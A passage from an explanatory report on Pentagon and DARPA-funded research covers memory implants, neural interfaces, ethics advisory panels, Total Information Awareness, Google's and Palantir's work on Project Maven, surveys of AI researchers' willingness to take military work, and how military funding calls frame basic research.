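Roeder, She and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, then examined the fixed patterns in 14 patients, with pictures of buildings included. They made 67 comparisons, each for one patient and one category of picture. Memory improved significantly in nine comparisons and worsened significantly in five. Across all categories, three patients did better with stimulation and four did worse. Nearly all the gains were in people who had impaired memory and received current on both sides of the brain. Patients with normal memory who received it on both sides did not improve in any category.

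This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to enhance healthy soldiers, but the evidence is weak. Each comparison had only about a 10 percent chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size, while scientists usually aim for 80 percent. The team explained that reaching 80 percent would take more than ten times as many trials, which was more than tired hospital patients could do.

By about 2023, researchers had tested the memory implant in more than 40 people, according to Codon, but nobody had turned it into a product. The electrodes were designed for temporary use. Elon Musk gave the researchers $1 million after their DARPA money ran out. Kernel, a brain-technology company, licensed some of the work but dropped it after about a year. The Pennsylvania team started its own company, Nia Therapeutics. Dong Song, who helped build the memory model, told Codon that "once the tech matures,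 DARPA leaves." The 2026 review *Advances in neuroprostheses* still calls current approaches to memory implants "largely exploratory".

### More neurons, and no surgery

The devices in these experiments communicated with at most a few hundred neurons. DARPA's Neural Engineering System Design (NESD) program aimed for implants that could record from a million neurons and stimulate 100,000. The agency hoped these implants would restore sight or hearing, which require far more detail than moving a cursor. In 2017 it awarded $65 million to six teams, some of which used electrodes while others used light to read and control cells.

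In December 2025, engineers at Columbia University described one of the strongest results, a paper-thin wireless implant they had tested in pigs and monkeys. It has 65,536 electrodes and can record from 1,024 of them at once. The implant is a large advance on older devices, but it does not come close to distinguishing a million neurons because it lies on the surface of the brain, where an electrode usually picks up the combined activity of many cells.

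Adding electrodes also does not keep an implant working. In Defense One's *The Pentagon's Push to Program Soldiers' Brains*, Doug Weber, a neural engineer and former DARPA program manager, says that implanted electrodes fail after months or years. Blood leaks into the tissue around them, and the nearby cells become less active.

DARPA began the Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology (N3) program in 2018 with a budget of at least $125 million. It wanted a portable device that could read from and write to several points in the brain without surgery. The skull blurs electrical signals and scatters light, so the teams tried combinations of light, ultrasound and magnetic fields. DARPA wanted them to finish by demonstrating a military task, such as controlling a drone.

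In 2022 an N3 team led by Rice University used a magnetic field to make fruit flies spread their wings in less than a second. The researchers had altered the flies' genes so that certain neurons responded to heat, and had injected iron particles that warmed up in the field. The method gave fast, precise control without wires, but it required gene therapy and an injection of metal particles, which most healthy soldiers would consider far more invasive than wearing a cap.

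### Healing and enhancement in the same programs

DARPA was open about its early interest in enhancement. Michael Goldblatt, who joined the agency in 1999, predicted that soldiers with "no physical, physiological, or cognitive limitation" would be essential in future wars. He assembled programs with names such as Metabolic Dominance and Peak Soldier Performance. Defense One reports that officials later presented brain research as a way to heal people because talk of mind-controlled weapons had become bad publicity. Ling said colleagues had told him that Congress had directed DARPA not to "build a superperson".

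DARPA's interest in enhancement was visible in public. After Scheuermann fed herself chocolate, researchers connected her implant to an F-35 fighter simulator, and DARPA showed the video at a conference on future war. Nathan received a sensor that let him feel infrared light, which people cannot normally detect. Sanchez, who ran DARPA's biology office, and Miranda described both experiments in an article for the public. They wrote that the need for surgery left the agency with the "ethically charged question" of how to bring the benefits to service members, most of whom are able-bodied. They presented N3 as part of the answer.

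The two aims also depended on each other. No ethics board would readily let researchers open a healthy soldier's skull to improve an ordinary memory, but epilepsy patients already had electrodes in place. Experiments on patients were therefore the only practical and acceptable way to start learning whether implants might one day help healthy people. The experiments also had a real medical purpose, since many of these patients had poor memories or depression.

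The writer Annie Jacobsen has suggested that DARPA probably developed prosthetic arms mainly to give robots better hands. Ling answered that his team had published all its work, and asked why anyone building a secret weapon would let adversaries read about it. His answer is persuasive about secrecy, but he also said "you can weaponize anything," and publication makes it easier for others to adapt a medical device for war.

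Munyon (2018), a neurosurgeon and Army Reserve officer who wrote as a civilian, suggests a more useful way to judge such projects in *Neuroethics of Non-primary Brain Computer Interface*. He divides devices into those that restore a function, those that augment a healthy person, and those that disrupt someone's autonomy, for example in an interrogation. He would then ask how hard it is to move a device from one use to another. An implant that calms a veteran with post-traumatic stress might also dull a soldier's reaction to killing. He accepts most medical research, even when someone could misuse it, but wants closer scrutiny when the Pentagon funds it.

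Munyon's worst case is a machine that detects signs of lying in the brain and automatically causes pain from outside the skull, leaving no injury. The CIA's drugs never worked as a truth serum, and no such machine exists. Munyon argues that doctors should agree on what to forbid before one is built.

### What the ethics panels could do

Ethics boards at three hospitals approved the later RAM experiments, and the Navy's office for the protection of research subjects also oversaw them. The memory patients signed a consent form for the research separate from the one for their surgery. This mattered because a patient who needs an operation might otherwise believe that the experiment is part of the treatment.

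DARPA's ELSI panels, by contrast, could only advise. William Casebeer, a program manager from 2010 to 2014, established the agency's neuroethics program, according to UC San Diego's *Panelist Bios*. Its outside advisers included Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University; James Giordano, a neuroethicist at Georgetown; and Steven Hyman, a former head of the National Institute of Mental Health. When DARPA chose the N3 teams in 2019, it said independent legal and ethical experts would follow the program and consider military and civilian uses.

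Defense One gives the most detailed public account of such advice, from the first meeting of Targeted Neuroplasticity Training, the program on learning through nerve stimulation. Hyman led a 90-minute discussion among teams from seven universities. They asked whether a superior could force subordinates to use the technology, who would decide how to use it, and whether schools or employers might discriminate based on a genetic test for how well someone responds to it. They also asked what would happen if the technology changed people's ability to tell right from wrong. Hyman particularly worried that a device that writes to the brain would affect nearby circuits involved in social and moral emotions.

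These were the right questions, but Weber, who managed the program, said "the main thing I remember is that we ran out of time." The discussion also took place after DARPA had chosen the teams and the goals. One team, at Arizona State University, had its own ethicist, who could continue the work. Weber said the ethicist's role was to anticipate problems before the technology got out.

None of these accounts names a program that an ELSI panel stopped or changed. SUBNETS comes closest to having an ethical limit in its design. Its researchers did not want to switch patients from sadness to happiness, so they tried to prevent extremes while leaving people able to feel sad about sad things. But Sanchez and Miranda do not attribute that choice to the ethicists, and a good psychiatrist might have made it without their advice.

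The advice may still have had an effect. A manager might drop a bad idea after a private conversation, before anyone writes a funding call, and leave no public trace. But outsiders cannot credit DARPA with changes they cannot see. Defense One learned about the 90-minute discussion from Weber and a DARPA spokesperson, not from published minutes or a written reply to the advisers.

### The 2014 framework

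At DARPA's request, a committee of the National Research Council examined how military agencies should handle the ethical, legal and social effects of new technologies, including neuroscience. In its 2014 framework, the committee suggested that officials consider each group a technology might affect, including researchers, soldiers who use it, enemies, civilians in a war zone and people who might later buy a civilian version. It also suggested that they ask what happens if the technology works imperfectly or if someone finds a use that its designers did not intend.

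The committee's reasons were partly practical. Its final chapter, the National Academies' *Findings and Recommendations*, describes DARPA's Policy Analysis Market, in which traders would have bet on political events to help predict them. Many people thought it might reward terrorists for carrying out attacks they had bet on, and the Pentagon canceled it in 2003 before researchers could find out whether the method worked. The committee argued that even an agency that cared only about its own future should try to foresee such reactions.

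It made four recommendations to agencies:

- Senior leaders should publicly commit to considering these issues and make a particular official or office accountable for them.
- Agencies should screen proposals, review the ones that raise concerns, watch for new problems as research proceeds, consult the public where needed, and periodically check whether these procedures work.
- Agencies should train program managers to recognize ethical problems.
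- Agencies should develop relationships with outside experts.

The committee asked for review "as lightweight as possible" rather than a second ethics board, because it feared that managers would treat a heavy procedure as a checklist. It also admitted that nobody can reliably predict how basic research will turn out, so it wanted agencies to keep reviewing a project as it proceeded rather than rely on one review at the start.

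Some of DARPA's later practice resembles this advice. N3 had advisers throughout the program, and the visiting scholar post that the agency piloted in 2024 brought outside expertise closer to its managers. But DARPA had neuroethics advisers before 2014, so their presence afterward does not show that it adopted the framework. Better evidence would be a funding decision that cites the framework, a record of proposals officials screened, or a project they changed midway. The 90-minute session two years later looks more like the old practice than the continuous monitoring the committee recommended.

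### Do advisers improve programs or lend them respectability?

People who favor working with DARPA argue that an ethicist working within a program can raise a problem while it is still easy to fix. The National Research Council committee thought that critics also improve the science, because they ask different questions from the people who want a project to succeed. It cited AIDS activists, whose ethical objections to slow drug approval persuaded the FDA to judge some drugs differently. Munyon similarly argues that if doctors refuse to discuss military uses, officers will decide without them.

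Critics reply that ethics advisers without power can serve DARPA better than the public. DARPA can tell a reporter that it consults independent ethicists, and readers may assume that the ethicists approved. The agency chooses whom to ask and when, and can keep the answers private. Some scientists preferred to refuse certain work altogether. Around 2010 the neuroscientist Curtis Bell asked colleagues to pledge not to knowingly help anyone use neuroscience to violate human rights or international law.

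The AIDS example supports the critics. The activists organized in public rather than serving as advisers chosen by the FDA, and the agency had to answer them in public. A public outcry also ended the Policy Analysis Market. But public pressure comes late and can be crude. It stopped an experiment that might have been harmless under different rules, which a good panel could have suggested quietly.

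Some people who advised DARPA have also raised concerns about security agencies or military enhancement. Giordano advised DARPA and co-wrote *Security threats versus aggregated truths*, which warns about secretive security agencies. Farahany advised the agency for years but had resigned from its ELSI committee by 2023. She has asked what happens to veterans who come to depend on an enhancement as part of who they are and must give it up when they leave the service.

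Advisers have even less influence once a company takes over. Researchers and managers from DARPA's programs have moved to Kernel, Facebook and a company connected to Google, and Codon quotes an estimate that DARPA directly or indirectly funded half of the American companies developing invasive implants. When Defense One asked Sanchez what rules the industry should have, he said that this was not DARPA's job and that the market would do more than laws to guide the technology. This means that the agency that knows the most about these devices stops asking who might misuse them at about the time they become useful.

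### Brain-sensing headphones and service members' data

The military can test wearable brain sensors without waiting for N3 to succeed. By 2026 the Air Force was funding a $1.2 million study, about 1 percent of N3's budget, of headphones made by Neurable, a Boston company that already sold a version to the public. Electrodes in the ear cushions pick up EEG signals, and software uses them to estimate how well the wearer is concentrating. The headphones cannot write to the brain, and they read much less from it than an implant does, but they are cheap enough to give to a whole unit.

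The ethics board's protections would no longer apply to these devices once the Air Force issued them as equipment, as with the hypothetical fatigue headset. A commander might then check who was losing concentration before a mission, which could prevent an accident, or use months of scores to decide whom to promote.

Ordinary privacy law gives service members limited protection. Federal health-privacy rules let doctors share medical information with commanders when the military considers it necessary for a mission. Colorado and California passed laws in 2024 that treat data from the nervous system as sensitive, but they regulate companies, not the Pentagon. A contract could add some protection by stating whether Neurable or the Air Force keeps the raw recordings, how long they keep them, and whether a supervisor may see an individual's results. Raw recordings pose a greater privacy risk than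 a focus score because better software might later extract information that nobody could read when the volunteer agreed.

RAND, a research organization that often works for the Pentagon, suggested in 2020 that the services create a way for troops to challenge harmful uses of brain-computer interfaces without disobeying an order. This would help troops whose commander openly demanded the data, but it would do little for those who never learned that the commander had seen it.

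### What the public thinks of brain implants

Americans are much more willing to accept brain implants for medical treatment than for enhancement. The Pew Research Center surveyed 10,260 US adults in November 2021 about computer chips in the brain that would let people process information faster and more accurately. Thirteen percent thought widespread use would be good for society, 56 percent thought it would be bad, and 78 percent would not want a chip themselves. But 77 percent favored using implants to help paralyzed people move, and 64 percent favored using them to treat mental decline in old age.

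An earlier Pew survey, in 2016, found similar caution. Sixty-nine percent were worried about implants that would improve healthy people's mental abilities and 34 percent were enthusiastic, with some people saying they were both. These answers suggest that DARPA had good reason to talk about amputees and memory loss, whatever else interested it. They also suggest that people might object if a device they had supported as a treatment became an enhancement for soldiers.

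Neither survey included a question about military funding, so they can't show whether DARPA's involvement makes people trust implants less. Some people might distrust a device because the Pentagon paid for it, while others might approve of it because it helped wounded veterans. Researchers could test this by describing the same implant to two groups and telling only one group who funded it.

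## Protests over military data mining and image analysis, 2002–2025

Two AI programs lost support when outsiders learned of them. They offer more direct evidence about trust than Pew's survey, which asked about brain chips that nobody could yet buy. Total Information Awareness (TIA) was DARPA's attempt to find terrorists by searching everyday records. Project Maven trained computers to recognize objects in drone video.

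### What Total Information Awareness would search

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, investigators found that the hijackers had left a trail of mostly lawful actions, such as taking flying lessons but showing little interest in takeoff or landing, buying one-way tickets with cash, and receiving deposits from abroad. In January 2002, DARPA created an Information Awareness Office to develop software that could detect such combinations before an attack. It was led by John Poindexter, a retired admiral. He had lost his job as President Reagan's national security adviser in 1986 over the Iran-Contra affair, a secret scheme to sell arms to Iran and fund Nicaraguan rebels.

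Investigators usually start with a suspect and then look for records. According to the National Academies' *The Total/Terrorist Information Awareness Program*, TIA would instead search the records of millions of people for suspicious patterns and then identify individuals. The records included visa and driver's license applications, car rentals, arrests, and purchases of airline tickets and chemicals. CBS News' *Fed Data-Mining Research Lives On* also lists credit, medical, education and housing records. Private companies held most of the databases.

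The Department of Defense's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) describes the program's main components. Genisys would let an analyst search many databases without knowing where the information was or how each database organized it. Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery would pull names, places and relationships out of text, connect them, and learn to tell a terrorist plot from similar but innocent activity. Another project would compare phone calls, payments and social contacts to distinguish a terrorist cell from an ordinary group. DARPA wanted the complete system to give a warning within an hour of a triggering event.

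Innocent people do many of the same things as terrorists, so even an accurate system would make many mistakes. Suppose it examined 200 million people, 1,000 of whom were planning attacks, and classified 99 percent of each group correctly. It would find 990 plotters but also flag about 2 million innocent people, so only about one in 2,000 people flagged would be a plotter. David Jensen, a computer scientist who worked on the program, acknowledged that "high numbers of false positives can result." DARPA proposed ways to measure the system's accuracy but never published results.

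Brian Sharkey, a contractor who had helped Poindexter propose the program, insisted that "we are not mining data on U.S. citizens," according to Nextgov's *Researchers still defending terror program* (2003). The Pentagon told Congress that the tests used only artificial data and legally obtained intelligence. But that intelligence could include information about Americans. The Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs* found that DARPA was testing tools at an Army center on data about "U.S. persons" that intelligence agencies could already use.

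### The privacy appliance

DARPA also funded research on protecting privacy, budgeting $3.9 million for it in fiscal 2003, about 3 percent of the $137.5 million it had requested for Poindexter's office. Teresa Lunt's team at the Palo Alto Research Center designed a "privacy appliance" that would stand between analysts and a database. An analyst could check whether the records contained a certain pattern without seeing any names. The appliance would release a name only to an authorized person with enough evidence, block any series of questions that together might reveal someone's identity, and keep a permanent log of every search. Someone outside the government would operate it.

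At Carnegie Mellon, Latanya Sweeney developed similar protections for a project that searched health records for signs of a biological attack. The protections would hide patients' names unless the evidence suggested that a patient needed treatment.

The National Academies identified serious gaps in these plans. Answers from two databases can identify a person when combined, even if each answer is harmless alone. One proposed technique would report only totals or averages for groups of people, but its supporters gave few details of how an analyst could use these to find a terrorist. The methods for hiding identities could not prevent harm once an authorized user had received the full records. More research might have solved some of these problems, but funding ended within a year.

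### How Congress ended the program

Poindexter described TIA openly at a DARPA conference in August 2002, but it became a national controversy only that November, when newspapers wrote about it. Groups on the left and right objected, and the office's seal, which showed an eye on top of a pyramid looking at the globe, added to their concern.

In January 2003 Senator Russ Feingold proposed a moratorium on data mining, saying he had been "surprised to learn" that the Pentagon had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it (Congressional Record, *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions*, 2003). In February Congress chose a milder amendment by Senator Ron Wyden. It let the research continue if the administration submitted a detailed report within 90 days, but required Congress to approve any deployment.

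The Pentagon submitted the report on May 20 and changed the program's name to Terrorism Information Awareness, because the old name had made some people think it would compile dossiers on citizens. It also promised legal reviews, an internal oversight board and a committee of outside advisers.

That summer, senators drew attention to another project from Poindexter's office, the Policy Analysis Market, the planned betting market on political events. Wyden told Government Executive that this discovery gave him another reason to keep trying to end the program (*Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness*, 2003). Poindexter resigned in August.

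Congress cut off TIA's funding in September. The Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003) reprints the ban, which covered TIA's components and any successor at any federal agency. Lawmakers told DARPA to close Poindexter's office immediately and allowed only four of the office's research efforts to stay at the agency, including speech translation and the health-records project.

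Congress made a large exception to the ban, letting intelligence agencies continue work on "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign intelligence, and put the details in a classified annex. The agencies could use these tools only in military operations abroad, or in foreign intelligence work done entirely overseas or against people who were not US citizens.

In December, after DARPA's program had ended, the Department of Defense's inspector general recommended that officials assess the effects on privacy before any similar research continued, and appoint someone to protect privacy as the technology developed.

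### What survived in secret

Two of TIA's most important parts moved to the Advanced Research and Development Activity, an office at the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. National Journal's *TIA Lives On* (2006) traced them through contracts, emails and unnamed intelligence sources. The prototype that linked TIA's tools, for which DARPA had awarded a $19 million contract, became "Basketball". Genoa II, meant to help analysts and officials anticipate attacks, became "Topsail". Their official descriptions repeated the old wording almost exactly. One employee of the contractor reminded colleagues that "TIA has been terminated and should be referenced in that fashion."

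These documents show that development of the tools continued, but they do not show that the NSA used them to spy on Americans. Basketball was funded until at least September 2004. By early 2006, the Air Force laboratory managing Topsail's contracts had said it was canceling the project for lack of funds. When Wyden asked at a hearing whether TIA projects had moved to other agencies, two senior officials said they did not know. A third, Michael Hayden, who had recently led the NSA, said he would like to answer in closed session.

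The privacy research ended. CBS News' *Privacy Safeguards Quietly Killed* (2004) reports that Lunt offered to adapt her software for a similar data-mining program at the same NSA office, but officials declined because they did not want to enter an area that Congress had refused to fund. Sweeney also presented her work to several agencies but received no money, and she said the tool "just sits there unused."

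The legal scholar K. A. Taipale predicted that ending TIA would be a "pyrrhic victory" for civil liberties, because similar work would continue in places that were harder to oversee. He was largely right about the research, but Congress did stop the Pentagon from openly building a system to search Americans' records, and it restricted the use of what survived. These were gains, though outsiders could not check whether the agencies obeyed the restrictions.

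### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. People first drew and labeled boxes around objects such as vehicles and buildings in stored video. A neural network then learned from these examples to do the same on new video. The project began with 38 kinds of object. Analysts checked the results, but the boxes influenced where they looked, and they could not tell from the label "vehicle" whether the people inside were fighters.

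Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the Maven software correctly identified tanks about 60 percent of the time, and much less often in snow, while soldiers in one Army corps were correct 84 percent of the time.

Google had an 18-month contract for the project. Many of its employees learned of this only in early 2018, from colleagues or from a report by the news site Gizmodo. The company said its software flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive uses only". Thousands of employees signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that "Google should not be in the business of war," and several resigned, as Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) recount in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*. The signatories asked Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build "warfare technology". In June 2018 Google announced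 that it would finish the contract but not renew it.

### Google's weapons pledge, 2018–2025

Google published AI principles a week later. It promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people. It also ruled out surveillance that violated international norms, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and uses that broke international law or violated human rights. The company said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, veterans' health care, and search and rescue.

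The pledge gave Google wide discretion. Causing injury is not the main purpose of a cloud service that stores drone video, even if the military later uses the video to plan a strike. Google also decided for itself whether a contract complied. In 2022 it became one of four companies that could compete for up to $9 billion in Pentagon cloud work.

On February 4, 2025, Google removed the list of forbidden uses. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, wrote that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. The new principles call for human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but they no longer list kinds of products that Google will not build.

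The pledge had lasted less than seven years, and employees could do little to preserve it. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The next month nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, but Google did not agree. In 2018 employees had threatened to embarrass Google when it earned little from the military and was competing fiercely for a small number of AI specialists. By 2025 its competitors were also seeking defense work, so employees who objected had fewer other places to work.

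### Maven without Google

Other companies continued Maven after Google left, most prominently Palantir, a data-analysis company that openly seeks military work. In 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to bring its Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five of the military's major commands, as Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*. The system displays labeled images alongside other intelligence and helps officers plan operations. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the contract's maximum value from $480 million to about $1.3 billion.

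Maven also came much closer to the use of force than Google had suggested in 2018. In February 2024 an official at US Central Command told Bloomberg that the military had used Maven to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. People still checked its suggestions and approved the strikes.

More than 100,000 military personnel used Maven by September 2026, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" other data analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Marine Corps expanded its own licenses in October 2026.

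### What AI professionals object to

Aiken, Kagan and Page surveyed AI specialists for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, to test whether they generally refused military work, as news coverage of the Google protest had suggested. Between March and May 2020 they emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at American companies in six metropolitan areas and received 160 responses. Of the 140 who rated their general attitude to Pentagon-funded AI projects, 38 percent were positive, nearly 40 percent were neutral, and less than a quarter were negative. CSET noted in a later article that only 7 percent were extremely negative.

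The survey included an experiment. Each person read about one of five imaginary Pentagon contracts that their employer might bid on, and said whether they would work on it. The purpose of the contract made a large difference:

| Imaginary contract | People who read it | Willing to work on it |
|---|---|---|
| Predict extreme weather for US disaster relief | 21 | 86% |
| Predict extreme weather for disaster relief with allies | 26 | 81% |
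| Make US soldiers more effective with augmented reality headsets | 19 | 42% |

Respondents were also less willing to work on the Pentagon's office systems than on disaster relief. Working with allies made no significant difference. In a separate question, a majority said they would be more willing if the money paid only for basic research, and just over 40 percent said the same about defensive projects. The ethical principles that the Pentagon had adopted that February had less effect. Two-thirds of respondents knew nothing about them, and over half said they did not affect their willingness.

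The main weakness is the 4 percent response rate. The sample resembled the wider group in location and employer size, but people who disliked the military may have been more or less likely to answer the email. The groups in the experiment were also small. The gap between disaster relief and the battlefield is too large to dismiss, but the exact percentages could be quite inaccurate.

Larger surveys found a similar pattern. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a late 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They overwhelmingly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons but were much less opposed to work on military logistics.

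A RAND team then described military uses of AI to software engineers and other technical staff. The scenarios differed in how far the AI was from the battlefield, how destructive the action was, and how closely a person supervised the software. Most of the AI experts did not oppose the Pentagon's basic mission or many military uses of AI, according to a summary by the bookseller Menrva Books (2022). About a third of those at three Silicon Valley companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses.

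All three teams ran their surveys before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Many people have since joined the field, and Maven has moved from an experiment to everyday use. The surveys are therefore a poor guide to how many AI workers would refuse military work now, though they may still show which kinds of projects people find hardest to accept.

### Secrecy or purpose

People who worked on TIA thought DARPA could have saved it by explaining it better, according to Nextgov's *DARPA ignored privacy concerns* (2003). A Pentagon advisory committee partly agreed, concluding in 2004 that "DARPA stumbled badly in its handling of TIA" and had lost credibility with Congress and the public (ASIS International, *Digging Deeper into Data Mining*, 2004). This view suggests that people can accept military research if officials are open about it, and that secrecy damages trust more than the military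 purpose does.

Both cases partly support this claim. Congress had not mentioned TIA by name in its 2003 defense laws, so even a senator could be surprised by it. A senior official then said the program cost $10 million that year, counting only the effort to combine its tools, while critics counted more than $100 million for the tools. In emails that The New York Times later published, Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI scientist at Google, advised colleagues to avoid any mention of AI when they announced the Maven contract. Employees who discovered the contract after Google had signed it had no chance to negotiate its limits and had good reason to wonder what else the company was hiding.

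Other employees may be just as poorly informed. Only 17 percent of those who answered a CSET question about funding said they always knew who paid for their projects. People who knew more about particular Pentagon AI projects also felt more positive about such work, but this does not prove that openness creates support, because people who like military work are more likely to learn about it.

On balance, though, the evidence is against the claim. DARPA's Poindexter announced TIA openly in a speech, and people objected to what he had announced. In May 2003 the Pentagon gave Congress a detailed description of each component, and four months later Congress ended the program. Google employees demanded that the company leave the business of war, and a more candid announcement would not have met that demand. In CSET's experiment, every respondent read an open description of the contract, yet willingness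 was about half as high for the battlefield headsets as for disaster relief.

When CSET also asked about the downsides of working on Pentagon AI projects, people most often chose discomfort with how the military would use their work. Security clearances and classification mattered more to those who already liked the idea of military work, and only one of the 17 people with a negative view chose them. But these are rules that restrict a researcher's own work, and none of the surveys measured the effect of a company hiding a contract.

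In both protests, people objected mainly to a particular use of the technology, not to military work in general. TIA's critics feared that the government would spy on ordinary Americans, and would probably have objected to the same system at a civilian agency. Most AI professionals in the CSET experiment accepted Pentagon money to predict storms. In a 2018 survey, the American public trusted the US military to develop AI in the public interest nearly as much as it trusted university researchers. Secrecy made both groups of protesters angrier and less willing to believe later assurances.

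### Whether protest stopped the research

Protest mostly moved the research to other organizations, as it had when MIT and Stanford gave up their weapons laboratories. Parts of TIA continued under new names in a classified budget, and Maven grew far larger under Palantir than it had been when Google left. The protest did not necessarily cause this growth, since Maven might have grown just as much with Google's help, but there is little sign that the protest limited it.

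TIA's critics had not opposed its privacy research, but that research suffered most. Congress could have banned the searches while still funding Lunt's and Sweeney's work, and required any agency that inherited the tools to use the privacy protections too. Congress's intelligence law that fall said agencies should develop privacy safeguards alongside data-mining tools, "not as an afterthought", but Lunt and Sweeney still received no money.

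When Google left Maven, the employees who worried most about the project also lost any chance to influence it from within, though they may not have had much influence anyway. In the CSET survey, 46 percent of respondents thought their opinions mattered when their company decided what funding to accept, while 35 percent disagreed. Leaving did at least keep Google's engineers from working on software that later helped choose targets, which matters to someone who does not want to take part in killing, even if another company does the work. But one company's refusal, such as Anthropic's in 2026, cannot by itself keep the military from buying similar technology from a competitor.

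## What military funding calls ask of university AI researchers, 2007–2026

Many university scientists share the CSET respondents' preference for basic research and seek military grants only for that kind of work. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) argue that the label "basic" means much less than it seems to. They studied the Pentagon's funding calls and concluded that calling research "basic" helps scientists avoid hard moral questions while they work toward military goals.

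The team started with 46,175 calls from the federal government's grants website, issued between late 2007 and late 2023. The Pentagon had issued 9,292 of them. Keeping only PDF files left 7,187 documents, too many to read closely, so the team used software to choose which ones to examine. A search engine found calls by keyword, date and agency. A clustering program grouped calls whose titles differed by only a few characters, usually the year, which showed the programs that the Pentagon reissues regularly. A topic model, which detects words that tend to appear together, sorted passages into 40 themes.

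The researchers then interpreted the chosen texts themselves. They did not try to measure how common each pattern was, and they describe their results as "indicative".

### Basic research with a military purpose

The Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship supports professors who do basic research. In its 2024 call, the Pentagon asked for "ambitious 'blue sky' research" with no specific application, but required it to be "related to long-term national security needs". It also wanted fellows to train students "for the defense workforce". In a call for historically Black colleges and universities, the Army Research Office suggested that laser sensing could survey a battlefield "in support of field artillery targeting". Other calls covered both basic and applied research and made little distinction between them.

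Widder and colleagues infer that applicants improve their chances by thinking like the Pentagon. That is plausible, but the wording of the calls alone does not show that the military changed anyone's research. By law, Pentagon research must have some potential military relevance, so officials have to mention that relevance. A mathematician might write the required sentence about national security and then prove the same theorem they would have proved on a civilian grant.

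Scientists and officials had the same argument during the Vietnam War. *Department of Defense R & D in the University* (Glantz and Albers, 1974) describes a study of all 111 Pentagon contracts that Stanford faculty held on February 9, 1971. The investigators compared each professor's account of a project with the Pentagon's description. The professors mostly described scientific questions, while the Pentagon's files often described a military need.

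In one case the Army had linked a study of disordered semiconductors to night-vision devices. The physicist in charge said there was "absolutely no connection". John Dawson, the Army Research Office's chief scientist, disagreed, saying that "basic research, like beauty, is in the eye of the beholder."

The Pentagon explained that it did not ask professors to state the military value of their work, because its own staff wrote that part. A proposal had to satisfy both outside referees, who judged the science, and scientists at a military laboratory, who judged whether the result would help them. The Pentagon received between four and ten proposals for every one it funded, so it could influence a field just by choosing among professors' own ideas. Glantz and Albers found that each project was objective science, but that the available money biased which projects scientists pursued.

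Sometimes the military wanted only a by-product of the research. The Navy paid for a particle accelerator at Stanford, although most of the physics had no apparent military use. The Navy was interested in the accelerator's very cold refrigerator, which could lead to better radar. The physicists could therefore pursue their own questions and still give the Navy what it wanted.

Applicants for the 2024 fellowship could read the sponsor's purpose in the call, whereas a Stanford professor in 1971 might not have known how the Army justified a grant.

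### "One small problem"

The team's second finding comes from following three basic research programs over the years: the Vannevar Bush fellowship; the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI), which funds mostly science and engineering; and the Minerva Research Initiative, which funded social science. In the programs' funding calls, officials often praised a method, admitted that it still had a flaw, and asked for research to fix it. Widder and colleagues call this the "one small problem" caveat.

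A 2021 MURI topic, for example, credited reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, with "dramatic success" at games such as chess. It then questioned whether the method would work on "problems of practical interest". The team argues that calls written this way turn every shortcoming of past research into a reason to spend more.

But much of science works this way. A medical funder might praise a cancer drug and then ask why it fails in some patients. The team did not compare the Pentagon's calls with those of civilian agencies, so it cannot show that the habit is more typical of military funders. Civilian funders also steer applicants. The National Science Foundation, for example, asks them to explain how their work will benefit society.

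The methods that the calls emphasized changed over time. In the late 2000s MURI calls often described problems in terms of control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system on course. Around 2012 they emphasized big data and the study of networks, and later AI. As recently as 2018, officials complained of deep learning's "crippling fragility", and several calls forbade applicants to use it. By 2020 a MURI topic cited the success of self-driving cars as evidence for machine learning, although those cars were still in limited trials. But the same topic also stated that tiny disturbances could easily defeat deep learning.

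The fellowship's neuroscience topic also changed. In 2016 it included brain-machine interfaces to help people recover from traumatic brain injury. The 2024 version described future interfaces that would "facilitate the integration of the warfighters and future AI agents". DARPA's brain programs had combined healing and enhancement, but the fellowship's 2024 topic no longer included the medical aim.

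### DARPA's imagined battlefields

Widder and colleagues searched DARPA's funding calls for the term "AI" and got 101 results from 2010 to 2023. Many described particular uses in war. In a 2019 call, DARPA's Strategic Technology Office sought technologies that would give the military "increased lethality in an era of eroding dominance". The office wanted to spread the steps of finding, tracking and attacking a target across many crewed and uncrewed machines.

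In 2010 DARPA asked for a "smart camera" that could ride on a robotic vehicle and recognize actions, such as a car approaching a checkpoint. One diagram showed a boy carrying an object toward a soldier, and DARPA wanted the software to predict that the boy would hand it over. The team points out that in a war the soldier might shoot the boy.

Some calls also rested on doubtful science. In 2020 DARPA offered postdoctoral fellowships for estimating the emotions of people wearing head-mounted cameras, which do not show the wearer's face. Researchers dispute whether software can read emotions even from faces, and the fellows would have had to infer them from speech, movement and other people's reactions.

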